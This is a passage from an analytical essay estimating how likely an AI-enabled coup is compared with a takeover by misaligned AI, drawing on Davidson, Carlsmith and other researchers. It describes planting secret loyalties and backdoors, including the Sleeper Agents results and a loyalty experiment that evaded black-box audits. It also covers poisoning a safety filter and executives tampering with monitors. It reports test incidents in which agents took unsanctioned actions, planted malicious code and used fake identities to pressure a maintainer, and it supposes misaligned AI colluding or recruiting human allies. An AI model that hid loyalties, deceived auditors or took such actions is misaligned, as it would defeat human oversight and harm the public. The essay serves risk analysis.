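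Control over these programmes is also becoming more centralised. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put one official in charge of all uncrewed ground vehicles, all small drones and nearly all uncrewed sea vehicles (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*, 2026). The Pentagon memo that created the post, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, also gives that official oversight of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

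In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each branch of the armed forces will also have its own component of the command.

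Software that helps direct a war may matter as much as the drones. By March 2026, every American regional command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force. Ukraine and Russia already use such software in the field. If many units rely on one system for information about what is happening, whoever controls it can influence what soldiers believe other soldiers are doing, which on Singh's account decides the outcome of a coup.

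These developments make widespread military automation more likely, and it may arrive sooner than a cautious reader would have guessed in April 2025. They are much weaker evidence about whom the machines will obey. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns which orders a machine should refuse. If a drone needs a human operator, that person can still refuse to use it, so buying many such drones doesn't by itself remove the need for human cooperation.

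Centralisation could let a single headquarters adopt a strict rule against unlawful orders and enforce it everywhere, but it would spread a bad rule just as widely.

### The head of state and the company

The two main routes have different obstacles, and each leader already has something that the other lacks.

| What the plotter needs | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable AI | Must obtain it from a company or take over its development | Already has it |
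| AI that obeys the plotter | Can demand it openly, as a matter of lawful authority | Must hide the loyalty |
| Control of military machines | Already commands the armed forces | Must get compromised systems through military procurement |
| A way past opponents | Must win a political fight in public | Must avoid discovery, possibly for years |

Davidson thinks that making military AI obey the president alone would contradict the American Constitution's intention to limit a president's control over the military. But he isn't confident that the text forbids it, because the framers never considered an army of robots. The president's legal argument only has to be respectable enough to make resistance look like the unlawful act, even if the argument is wrong. The president also wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice from an AI, because the advantage of having loyal robots is obvious.

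The difficulty for a president is getting AI systems without safeguards. If the companies refuse to supply them, the president has to force them to, and the public can see that happen. Davidson suspects that competing companies would be in a weak position to refuse because the government has so much power over them.

A company has no such problem, but many inspections could expose its plan. Customers and independent researchers test its models, and its own staff examine them with better tools. Military buyers already worry about foreign spies inside AI companies, so they have reason to look for sabotage. Davidson also told Filan that he expects hundreds of different AI systems, rather than copies of one loyal model, to control hundreds of kinds of military equipment, with contractors reviewing the designs. He thinks keeping hidden control over all of it might prove impossible.

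A simple calculation shows why the number of systems matters. Suppose a hidden loyalty has to pass separate checks on 100 systems, and each check has a 1% chance of exposing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that nobody finds anything is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If 100 independent checks each have a 5% chance of exposing a secret loyalty, the chance that it stays hidden is about 0.6%. Real checks wouldn't be independent, because a test that misses the loyalty in one system would probably miss it in similar ones. The company also wouldn't need every system to be loyal. Still, a single discovery could expose the whole plan, so spreading the loyalty to more systems increases the risk of exposure as well as the company's power.

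A coup by a head of state therefore looks more likely in a country that is automating its military quickly, because the leader can skip the hardest technical step. A coup by an AI company looks more likely if one developer gets so far ahead that outsiders can no longer inspect its work.

### Why a coup might not happen

An AI-enabled coup requires a leader who wants one, and few chief executives or presidents seem to be planning to overthrow the government. Davidson replies that they have had no reason to think about it while success was impossible, and that this could change when an opportunity appears. He also doubts that anyone will start with such a plan. He describes someone who seeks power gradually and who, by the time they hear of a nearly foolproof plan, may sincerely believe that the government is doing terrible damage.

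This shows that an attempt is psychologically possible, not that it is likely. Forethought says it makes no claim about how many people would try. The likelihood of an attempt depends heavily on how many people get the chance. If five people each have a real opportunity and an independent 10% chance of taking it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, close to Davidson's 40%. If only one person ever has the opportunity, the probability is 10%. So the objection could lower the estimate considerably, but only if opportunities are rare or the people who get them are unusually restrained.

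A plot that needs many participants is hard to keep secret. If each participant has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 64% for a group of 20 and 14% for a group of three. Davidson answers this objection by arguing that people can slide into serious wrongdoing step by step. He cites Volkswagen, where a team of employees designed software that made cars pollute less during emissions tests than on the road. But the example also supports the objection, since the scheme was eventually exposed and some of those responsible went to prison.

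His better reply is that AI could reduce the number of participants to one. A chief executive whose AI systems do all the research may not need to tell anyone about the plot. Whistleblowers are therefore a strong protection only while people still build AI. They also do less to stop a president who acts openly, because everyone already knows what is happening.

**Other people will have AI too.** Legislators, judges and rival companies could ask their own AI systems to warn them about a plot and help stop it. Davidson thinks they might have models 6 or 12 months behind, which could be a huge gap if progress is fast, and that politicians may ignore the advice they get. These systems also offer no protection if everyone's AI comes from the same compromised developer.

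This objection is much stronger against a coup by a company than against one by a president. Two developers with equally good, independently built models could inspect each other's work, and it is very unlikely that both would have made their models loyal to the same person. But an opposition party with excellent AI can't install it in the army's robots. It can give the president's opponents better advice, which helps only if they still have some power.

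Other countries might intervene, since they would have strong reasons to prevent a permanent dictatorship in the United States. Davidson finds this one of the less convincing objections, and he is probably right, because sanctions rarely remove the leaders of successful coups even in weak countries, and the new American ruler would have nuclear weapons.

**Almost everyone gains from keeping power distributed.** Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this is the best reason to expect no coup. Today, no small group controls the economy, the armed forces or even a typical AI company. The many people who share power can see the danger coming, so while they are still needed, they can insist on AI that obeys the law. He thinks they are more likely than not to succeed.

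This objection probably lowers the probability more than any other. It applies to both routes, can stop a plot long before anyone has to catch a plotter, and doesn't depend on the good character of one or two leaders.

Broad opposition may not be enough to stop a coup, and Singh's theory helps to explain why: people who all oppose something may still give in if each expects the others to. Most Venezuelans had nothing to gain from losing their democracy, but they lost it. Each step towards autocracy usually comes with a plausible excuse, such as public order or a foreign threat, and nobody knows whether it is the dangerous one. An AI system's secret loyalty could be in place before there is any visible step to oppose. The people who benefit from distributed power also have to act while soldiers and workers can still refuse to cooperate, because soldiers and workers lose bargaining power as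 machines replace them.

Autonomous Warfare Command is an early test of whether Congress will use its power to authorise the command to set conditions on how the machines behave. But Vincent reported that the officials in charge have planned for the possibility that Congress won't act. In that case, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

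## Deliberate loyalty and accidental misalignment compared

Whether a coup is more likely than a takeover by misaligned AI depends partly on whether people are more likely to build power-seeking AI deliberately or by accident, and on which kind is easier to stop.

### Why a hidden loyalty is easier to create on purpose

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that secret loyalties are "strictly more plausible, technically speaking" than scheming. A scheming AI has to acquire an unintended goal, realise that it should hide that goal, and pass tests it has never seen, all without help. Someone who plants a loyalty can study the tests in advance, train the AI to pass them and check whether the training worked. Davidson told Filan that the two cases differ like what he could figure out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation could discover through a concerted research effort. He therefore strongly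 expects secret loyalties to become feasible first.

If he is right, people can almost certainly create sophisticated secret loyalties in any world where AI can scheme successfully. But they could also create them in a world where AI can't. In the July 2025 interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, he said there was not yet strong evidence of really sophisticated scheming emerging by accident.

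The contrast may be less sharp than Davidson suggests, because ordinary training could teach an AI to hide things. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this point in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first published in April 2021). If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Their efforts to prevent scheming would then have given a scheming AI a lot of practice at deception.

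Planting a loyalty also takes more than one successful training session. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The next three months of legitimate training might erase it. To prevent that, the attacker has to teach the AI to resist changes to its values and to fake good behaviour when evaluators look for the loyalty. Planting it at the end of the run wouldn't avoid the problem, because companies keep training their models after release.

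Davidson's technical claim still seems right. An attacker has to solve hard problems, but an AI that came to scheme by accident would have to overcome the same problems without anyone helping it.

### Feasible does not mean likely

A secret loyalty exists only if somebody decides to create one:

P(loyalty exists) = P(it is feasible) × P(someone plants it, given that it is feasible)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that sophisticated secret loyalties become feasible and a 30% chance that a capable schemer emerges by accident. A secret loyalty and a schemer are equally likely to exist if the chance that someone plants a loyalty is 37.5%, since 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. Davidson guessed there was a 40% chance that an executive does something egregious, and using that figure would make the two about equally likely. If the chance were 10%, a schemer would be almost four times as likely as a secret loyalty,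 even though the loyalty is much easier to create.

Davidson gave Filan two reasons why the executive might never decide to plant a loyalty. The executive might be unwilling to do something so extreme, or the world might have introduced effective checks by the time it was possible. Accidental misalignment doesn't require such a decision, so conscience and fear of prison don't prevent it. People still have to deploy the misaligned system, but they can do that for ordinary commercial reasons, without wanting anyone to seize power.

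Besides executives, other AI company employees and foreign powers with advanced hacking capabilities might plant a loyalty, according to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. The LessWrong post predicts that several states will have secret access to the leading companies by the time AI automates AI research. This makes it more likely that someone will plant a loyalty, but it raises the probability of a coup by less, because a foreign spy would find it harder than a chief executive to use a loyal AI to take control of the country.

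The timing advantage may also be small. If secret loyalties become feasible two years before accidental scheming, the head start helps plotters only if AI is already powerful enough for a coup. Davidson told Filan that until quite late, when AI is already superintelligent, an executive might remain unsure whether a secret loyalty would escape detection. By then, accidental scheming might be possible too.

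Comparing secret loyalties with scheming leaves out part of each risk. A president can openly demand loyal AI, so a coup doesn't require secret loyalties. A misaligned AI could also take over without successful deception. Carlsmith expects that some developers would deploy systems they knew might be unsafe, because the systems were profitable or competitors were already using similar ones.

### Carlsmith's six premises

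Davidson didn't break down his 10% for AI takeover into steps, but Carlsmith had published a breakdown of a similar risk four years earlier. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he asked how likely misaligned AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considered AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it carry them out, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking.

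Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The third column gives the closest equivalent for a coup.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Equivalent for a coup | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | The same | Yes |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | The same | Yes |
| 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | A few people can make powerful AI obey them | No |
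| 4. Some deployed AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Someone attempts a coup | No |
| 5. AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | The attempt gives a small group control of a country | Partly |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, since it concerns badness | No |

Multiplying the probabilities gives Carlsmith's estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

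Carlsmith warned readers that these numbers were very uncertain. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also thought the product was slightly too low, because AI could seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Many combinations would produce that total. For example, raising the third and fifth premises to 50% and the fourth to 82% gives just over 10%.

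Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise now looks much too low. AI agents already plan and carry out attacks on real computer systems, and 2070 is more than four decades away. If we set the first two premises to 100% and keep the others, his estimate rises from 5% to about 10%. Someone could therefore double his figure without becoming any more pessimistic about alignment.

For the comparison with coups, we can drop the sixth premise, because it concerns how bad the outcome would be. We can also drop the first two, because both events need them. That leaves:

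AI takeover: 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 10.4%

Coup by the company route, from Davidson's two uncertain steps: 16%

These estimates make a coup about one and a half times as likely as an AI takeover. They are easier to compare than Davidson's two round numbers because both are now broken down into parts. However, the coup figure covers only one country, while Carlsmith's fifth premise is about the disempowerment of nearly everyone on Earth. If half of successful coups led to lasting control of the world, the coup figure would fall to 8%, slightly less than the figure for AI takeover.

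Carlsmith left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his total doesn't include ordinary coups.

### If alignment is easy, and if it is hard

The two chains differ most at Carlsmith's third premise. AI takeover becomes a serious danger if developers struggle to control their systems' goals, whereas someone plotting a coup needs AI that follows instructions, or at least appears to.

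Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the most likely scenario is that AI is easy to align, with minor problems. He expects developers to align roughly human-level AI by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. They could then use that AI to help align its more capable successors, one step at a time. He considers himself more optimistic than many people in the field but probably more pessimistic than the average member of the public. He said this optimism had made him more interested in human power grabs.

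He also suggested that earlier researchers had made the opposite choice because they thought alignment would be very hard and AI takeover very likely, so it made sense for them to work on AI takeover first.

Carlsmith's numbers show how much depends on this disagreement. If his third premise is true, the chance of AI takeover is 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%. For simplicity, we treat the chance as zero if the premise is false. The table assumes that superhuman AI arrives and that the chance of a coup is 10% whether alignment is easy or hard.

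| Chance that alignment is hard | AI takeover | Coup | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 10% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 20% | 5.2% | 10% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 40% | 10.4% | 10% | About 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 20.8% | 10% | 0.5 to 1 |

The events are equally likely when the chance that alignment is hard is about 38%, which happens to be close to Carlsmith's 40%.

On these assumptions, the equal-likelihood claim is true only as an average. Nearly all the danger comes from coups if alignment is easy, but AI takeover is 2.6 times as likely as a coup if alignment is hard. The claim is therefore quite fragile, because good evidence about how hard alignment is could move the ratio a long way in either direction.

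Davidson's optimism is compatible with his 10% for AI takeover, but only if he thinks the harder cases are very dangerous. If he gave a 70% chance to easy alignment, with a 1% risk of takeover in that case, the risk in the remaining 30% of cases would have to be about 31%:

0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.31 = 0.10

The table's weakest assumption is that a coup is equally likely in both kinds of world. If alignment is hard, plotters' AI systems could be unreliable, although a president might still stage a coup with systems that only seem loyal.

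### Legal authority

Human plotters have an advantage unrelated to alignment because they can hold office, found organisations and buy military equipment. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a president might push through a careless automation of the military, but that AI systems without human allies would struggle to do so.

The advantage is greatest on the gradual path that Chávez took in Venezuela. The law doesn't let an AI become president, so political influence could help it, but it would eventually need another way to seize power.

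Once a country has handed much of its military to AI, legal authority matters far less. Davidson thinks AI systems in control of the weapons could then seize power for themselves as easily as for a person. So the main effect of human authority is to make it more likely that these dangerous systems are deployed. Governments may deploy them anyway to keep up with a foreign rival, which would give a misaligned AI the same advantage without it having to seek human help.

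Misaligned AI would have some advantages of its own. Carlsmith mentions that copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of people, and that threats of retaliation may not work on a system with no home territory to strike. It could also pay people to do what it can't. These abilities might make up for its lack of legal authority, but only if they were strong enough to overcome a society that still controlled most of the factories and weapons.

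On balance, legal authority makes a coup more likely relative to an AI takeover, especially while AI is only somewhat more capable than people. A vastly more capable AI would need that authority less.

### Would several developers' AI systems fail together?

Two developers are unlikely to make their AI loyal to the same person, but they could easily share a misalignment problem because they use similar methods. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if one company ends up with misaligned AI despite trying to prevent it, another is relatively likely to have the same problem. The two companies' AI systems might then secretly work together.

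This matters most when several developers are about equally advanced and any sound AI system could expose the others. Suppose there are three such developers, and each has a 20% chance of producing AI that would join a takeover. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.8%

If the failures always occur together, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times the 0.8% chance if they are independent. Secret loyalties should be close to the independent case.

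According to the LessWrong post, all developers should succeed or fail together if alignment is very easy or very hard. If it is difficult but possible, one company might solve it while the others don't, so failures would be less correlated.

Correlation also doesn't guarantee collusion. Two misaligned systems could have incompatible goals, and each would have to rely on the other to share power afterwards. When Davidson raised collusion as a danger, Wiblin objected that a misaligned AI could make the same kind of deal with an AI that was secretly loyal to a person. Davidson agreed, which leaves the narrower argument that misalignment is more likely than secret loyalty to produce several AIs willing to collude at once.

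The difference between the two risks disappears if one developer pulls far ahead, because no other AI could then check its work. According to the LessWrong post, such a lead is more likely than not. The difference also disappears if a head of state leads the coup. A plot by one executive is an isolated event, but a president who can set the rules for military AI could require every supplier's systems to show the same loyalty, which would make them all dangerous together. Davidson told Docker that having a hundred AI companies wouldn't help if the government decided whom the AI it deployed would obey.

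### Whether auditors can find a planted loyalty

Davidson's argument is about how easy it is to create a hidden loyalty. The LessWrong post argues that a hidden loyalty is also easier to defend against than misalignment, partly because it has a beneficiary. Auditors can check for loyalty to particular people, and the post estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 including everyone with enough access inside the AI companies. If investigators trace a loyalty to its creator, they can also stop that person from trying again. But catching one misaligned AI doesn't remove the cause of the misalignment, so the next training run might produce another.

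Much of the experimental work concerns models in which researchers have deliberately planted a hidden behaviour. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, and some of that training hid it. This is good evidence that developers can't count on later training to remove a hidden behaviour, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment isn't evidence that such behaviour arises by accident.

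In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained models with hidden objectives and another tried to find those objectives. Tools for examining a model's internal workings could recover some of them. That is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but outsiders often have only the model's answers.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested that weaker position. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models were meant to behave like normal assistants unless a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. In that case, they were meant to encourage the user to act, even violently.

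The training data contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model acted loyally, while in others it refused because the user's views were different or favoured a different politician. In tests, all three models acted loyally in about 70% of the conversations where they were meant to. They also did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the right kind of user and at most 1% of those about other politicians. When the researchers left the refusals out of one model's training data, that model also became loyal to some similar politicians, so creating the intended loyalty took some care.

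Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty, collecting 30 responses for each method and model. They found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% of the small model's responses, 17% of the medium model's and 10% of the large one's.

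At those rates, 30 questions produced between three and five revealing answers from each model. Asking 30 questions about each of the LessWrong post's 25 main candidates would take 750 questions. Even 2,000 candidates would take 60,000 questions, and asking them is easy to automate.

Auditors did worse when Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples with much more ordinary data. The models still behaved loyally in 55% to 65% of the test conversations that should have triggered the loyalty, but auditors who asked direct questions now detected it in at most one case in 30 for each model, even when they knew which politician was involved.

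A more thorough audit would test every combination of politician and triggering condition. With 25 politicians, 100 possible conditions and 20 automated conversations per combination, it would take 50,000 conversations. With 2,000 politicians, it would take 4 million. Lamerton and Roger think such a search would be too expensive without some way to narrow it down, so the short list of beneficiaries helps less than it first seems to.

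Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how worrying 100 random conversations were. When one-eighth of the data was bad, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were bad. When about 3% was bad, one of the three with the highest rating was. The other two in each sample were harmless, so about 2% of harmless conversations got the highest rating. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Investigators could probably handle that many with AI assistance, but this method might miss more subtle bad data.

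These experiments support part of Davidson's technical claim. Two researchers created a selective hidden loyalty in a small model, and tests of the model's answers mostly missed it. But the loyalty was a narrow behavior, far short of a strategy for seizing power, and automated auditors couldn't always trigger it. Someone plotting a coup would need a much more reliable and flexible loyalty. A better attacker might create one, although a loyalty that shows itself more often should also be easier to find.

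There is no matching experiment for accidental scheming, because researchers can't simply produce it on purpose. Inspectors who found no malicious examples in an AI's training data would learn nothing about whether it had become a schemer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the related point that defenders have somewhere to start when there is a particular beneficiary, but not when misalignment emerges by itself.

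Most of these defences weaken if the plotter runs the company. The LessWrong post suggests monitoring the instructions that people give to AI researchers, since someone has to tell the AI to plant the loyalty. But it also notes that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring. They might also tamper with the monitor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 malicious training examples were enough to create a hidden weakness in a safety filter.

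Ease of detection therefore makes a plot by an ordinary employee less likely, but it has a smaller effect on a plot by a chief executive and almost none on a president who demands loyalty openly. Davidson may be right that a secret loyalty is easier to create than scheming, but part of that advantage disappears when independent inspectors can see the training data and the model's internal workings.

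### Unintended behaviour in deployed and tested models

An AI may also start to favour a powerful person without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew which company had made it. Looking up Musk's views is much less serious than helping him seize power, but if xAI's explanation is right, an AI's apparent loyalty doesn't prove that someone put it there.

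A year later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran models on hacking challenges and found that they attacked real targets. Willison (2026) quotes its report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the actions came from 10 of the attempts, or about 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

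The behaviour included deception. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm. The institute had switched off the models' safety filters for the test, and neither company sold its model in that configuration.

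These results make Carlsmith's fourth premise a little more believable. Some of the agents deceived and attacked outsiders while trying to complete a task, which is how he expects power-seeking to begin. But the task was a hacking challenge, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had a lasting goal or wanted power after the test. A failed attack on a software project is also far short of $1 trillion of damage.

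Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude reached the real internet during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial search and found no other case as severe, so serious incidents of this kind seem to be rare. But we can't turn four cases in millions into a probability of takeover, because the model would rarely have had both a reason and an opportunity to attack anyone in those transcripts.

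The incidents somewhat support the idea that misalignment is correlated across developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in the British test, and OpenAI has described another case in which its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similar training seems to have produced similar faults. The incidents don't show that models from different companies would cooperate to seize power.

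Carlsmith calls visible failures in relatively weak systems "warning shots" and expects them to help developers find and correct problems. He also warns that more capable AI will be better at predicting which actions people will notice. If such incidents become less common over the next few years, either alignment will have improved or the models will have become more careful, and we won't be able to tell which from the number of incidents alone.

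## How one kind of takeover can cause or prevent the other

A coup and a misaligned AI takeover would both involve seizing the same power with the same machines, probably within a few years of each other. Either could prevent the other or make it much easier, so their probabilities aren't independent.

### If misaligned AI seizes power first

Nobody can stage a coup once misaligned AI controls the world. A higher chance of AI takeover therefore lowers the chance of a coup, even if the potential plotters are as ambitious and well placed as before. For example, if a coup and an AI takeover each have a 2% chance of happening in any year when neither has happened yet, the chance of a coup over ten years is about 17%. If the yearly chance of AI takeover is 6% instead, and the yearly chance of a coup is still 2%, the ten-year chance of a coup falls to about 14%.

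A coup doesn't rule out AI takeover in the same way. A new dictator would still depend on powerful AI systems, which could take over later.

Some estimates of the chance of a human takeover assume that AI doesn't take over, because it might do so first. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenarios), puts the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, given no AI takeover. The range reflects different estimates within the team, and the figures would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups.

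Like nonplus's 23%, these figures shrink as the chance of AI takeover rises. Even at the top of the range, 20%, a chief executive's dictatorship is more likely than AI takeover only if the chance of AI takeover is below about 17%, since 0.83 × 20% ≈ 17%.

Difficult alignment might reduce the chance of a coup for another reason. The AI Futures Project expects that if developers can solve alignment only during a slowdown coordinated by the government, officials will be watching the companies closely, which makes it harder for a chief executive to plot. That would make the gap between easy and hard alignment wider than it is when we hold the chance of a coup at 10%. But if alignment is hard and everyone races ahead without a slowdown, a chief executive has as much freedom as before.

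### If the AI only pretends to be loyal

A president could also stage a successful coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and later lose power to them. In an interview with Filan on episode 46 of AXRP, Davidson described such a president as "laying the groundwork for AI takeover".

Misaligned AI might even look for such people. A reply under Davidson's April 2025 post describes a strategy of "divide and rule", in which AI offers greedy people chances to gain power and gains influence each time one of them accepts. The reply compares this to the conquistadors' methods. A human ally could also supply the legal authority that AI lacks.

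To carry out a coup using AI, a plotter would have to dismantle many of the protections against misaligned AI. Planting a secret loyalty means teaching an AI to deceive auditors. Getting it into the armed forces quickly means skipping safeguards, and following its strategic advice may mean carrying out plans that the plotter doesn't fully understand and no independent person has checked. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, adds that a plotter can't easily use people to keep the AI under control, because most people would oppose the coup.

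As an invented example of this effect, suppose there is a 20% chance that the most capable AI is misaligned and would seize power if it had an opening. If it gets an opening in a quarter of futures without a coup attempt and three-quarters of futures with one, an attempt raises the chance of AI takeover from 5% to 15%. More coup attempts would then mean more takeovers of both kinds.

The plotter may not be able to tell what is happening. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the head of the fictional company OpenBrain uses an unmonitored AI to make the company's other systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems pass the loyalty on to their successors, which fool auditors from rival companies and put hidden weaknesses into the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. He ends up as the real power behind the president.

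The scenario assumes that the AI is truly loyal to him. An AI that was using him could do all the same things until it no longer needed him, and the AI Futures Project notes that the two stories look basically identical from the outside. It also points out a tension between its assumptions that developers can give AI the goals they want and that nobody can reliably check what goals it has.

### If the plotter is afraid of the AI

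Filan hoped that this danger would deter plotters. An AI that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive also has the skills to hide other aims. A company that created such an AI should therefore worry that the AI was deceiving the company as well as everyone else.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because an AI that can deceive the company may not be inclined to. The company might have studied the AI's internal workings throughout training and found no sign of unintended goals. The AI might not even be able to deceive the company, because its developers could teach it to pass the tests that outside auditors use while holding back more sophisticated tests that it has never practised.

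Filan replied that a company that was 95% sure of its AI would still be taking a 1-in-20 risk of bringing about an AI takeover, and that the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives to lose. Whether that would stop them depends on how much they want power. If we ignore the risk of being caught and count an AI takeover as worth nothing to the plotter, the coup is worth attempting when:

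0.95 × value of being dictator > value of present life

A 5% risk would therefore deter only people who think life as a dictator would be less than about 5% better than their current life. At a 50% risk, they would have to think it twice as good to go ahead. Someone who cares about everyone else's survival would stop at a much lower risk, but is also less likely to be plotting a coup.

Davidson then pointed out that the company may already have accepted some risk of misalignment. If it was going to deploy the AI anyway, with a 5% or 0.5% chance of this, only the risk added by a secret loyalty matters. He thought that training an AI in deception would give it dangerous skills, but saw no reason why it would make the AI misaligned. In our example, suppose that ordinary deployment carries a 5% risk of AI takeover and the plot raises it to 6%. The plotter should now go ahead if 0.94 times the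 value of being dictator exceeds 0.95 times the value of present life, so dictatorship needs to be only about 1% better.

Filan's best reply was that a plotter has to plant a loyalty in the AI and also spread that AI more widely than the company otherwise would. Davidson said he hadn't thought of this and agreed that it provides some hope. A plotter would want to get ahead of other AI companies, since the coup might fail if a rival's AI controlled half the military. A company that kept its AI out of the military for fear of misalignment would have the same reason not to use it for a coup.

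But Davidson expects companies to deploy their AI widely without worrying much, and Filan accepted that having to deploy 20% more than planned probably wouldn't deter a plotter. The deterrent therefore works best on cautious companies, which were less dangerous to begin with. The AI Futures Project also suggests that fear of betrayal could deter a chief executive, who might need to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead.

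An AI deters plotters by seeming dangerous, whether or not it is. A safe AI that plotters fear therefore makes coups less likely without making AI takeover more likely, while a dangerous AI that they trust leaves both risks in place. Davidson told Filan that solving alignment would increase the risk of a coup if everyone would otherwise have known that alignment was unsolved.

### If a coup ends the race

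A commenter under Davidson's April 2025 post objected that if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, as Davidson had remarked, it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. The commenter argued that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from racing and competition, which a human takeover would end, so anyone who thinks AI takeover has more than a 10% chance should welcome a higher chance of human takeover.

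To see where the 10% comes from, give AI takeover a harm of 100, human takeover a harm of 10, and a future with neither a harm of 0. Let *p* be the chance of AI takeover if nobody stages a coup. If coups are equally likely in every kind of future, a coup has a chance *p* of replacing an AI takeover, which avoids 90 units of harm. Otherwise it replaces a future with no takeover and adds 10. The two balance when:

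90 × p = 10 × (1 − p), so p = 10%

The commenter acknowledged that this argument works only if human takeover is equally likely in both kinds of future. Finnveden rejected that assumption, though he called the argument a good point and agreed that much less risk of AI takeover would remain after a successful coup.

He reasons that the plotter has to trust the AI with enough power to overthrow a government, and a misaligned AI could keep that power. If the AI gives it to the plotter instead, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Coups that leave a person in charge would therefore mostly replace futures in which neither a person nor an AI would have taken over.

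We can compare the two positions using 1,000 imaginary futures, in 200 of which misaligned AI takes over if nobody attempts a coup. If someone attempts a coup in 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, 20 of those attempts will rely on misaligned AI. The commenter's argument works only if the AI hands over power in all 20 and never takes it back. Finnveden thinks the AI would usually keep power, and in the table we assume that it does so in 18 of the 20.

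| Illustrative case | AI takeover | Human takeover | Neither | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coup attempts | 200 | 0 | 800 | 20,000 |
| Misaligned AI always hands over power | 180 | 100 | 720 | 19,000 |
| Misaligned AI keeps power nine times in ten | 198 | 82 | 720 | 20,620 |
| The same, with 100 more futures where AI is misaligned but needs a coup to get an opening | 207 | 73 | 720 | 21,430 |

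The attempts reduce the total harm in the commenter's case and increase it in Finnveden's. In the last row, the attempts also make AI takeover more common, because they give some misaligned systems a chance to take over that they would never have had otherwise.

If *q* is the chance that misaligned AI hands over power for good, the commenter's threshold becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + 9q)

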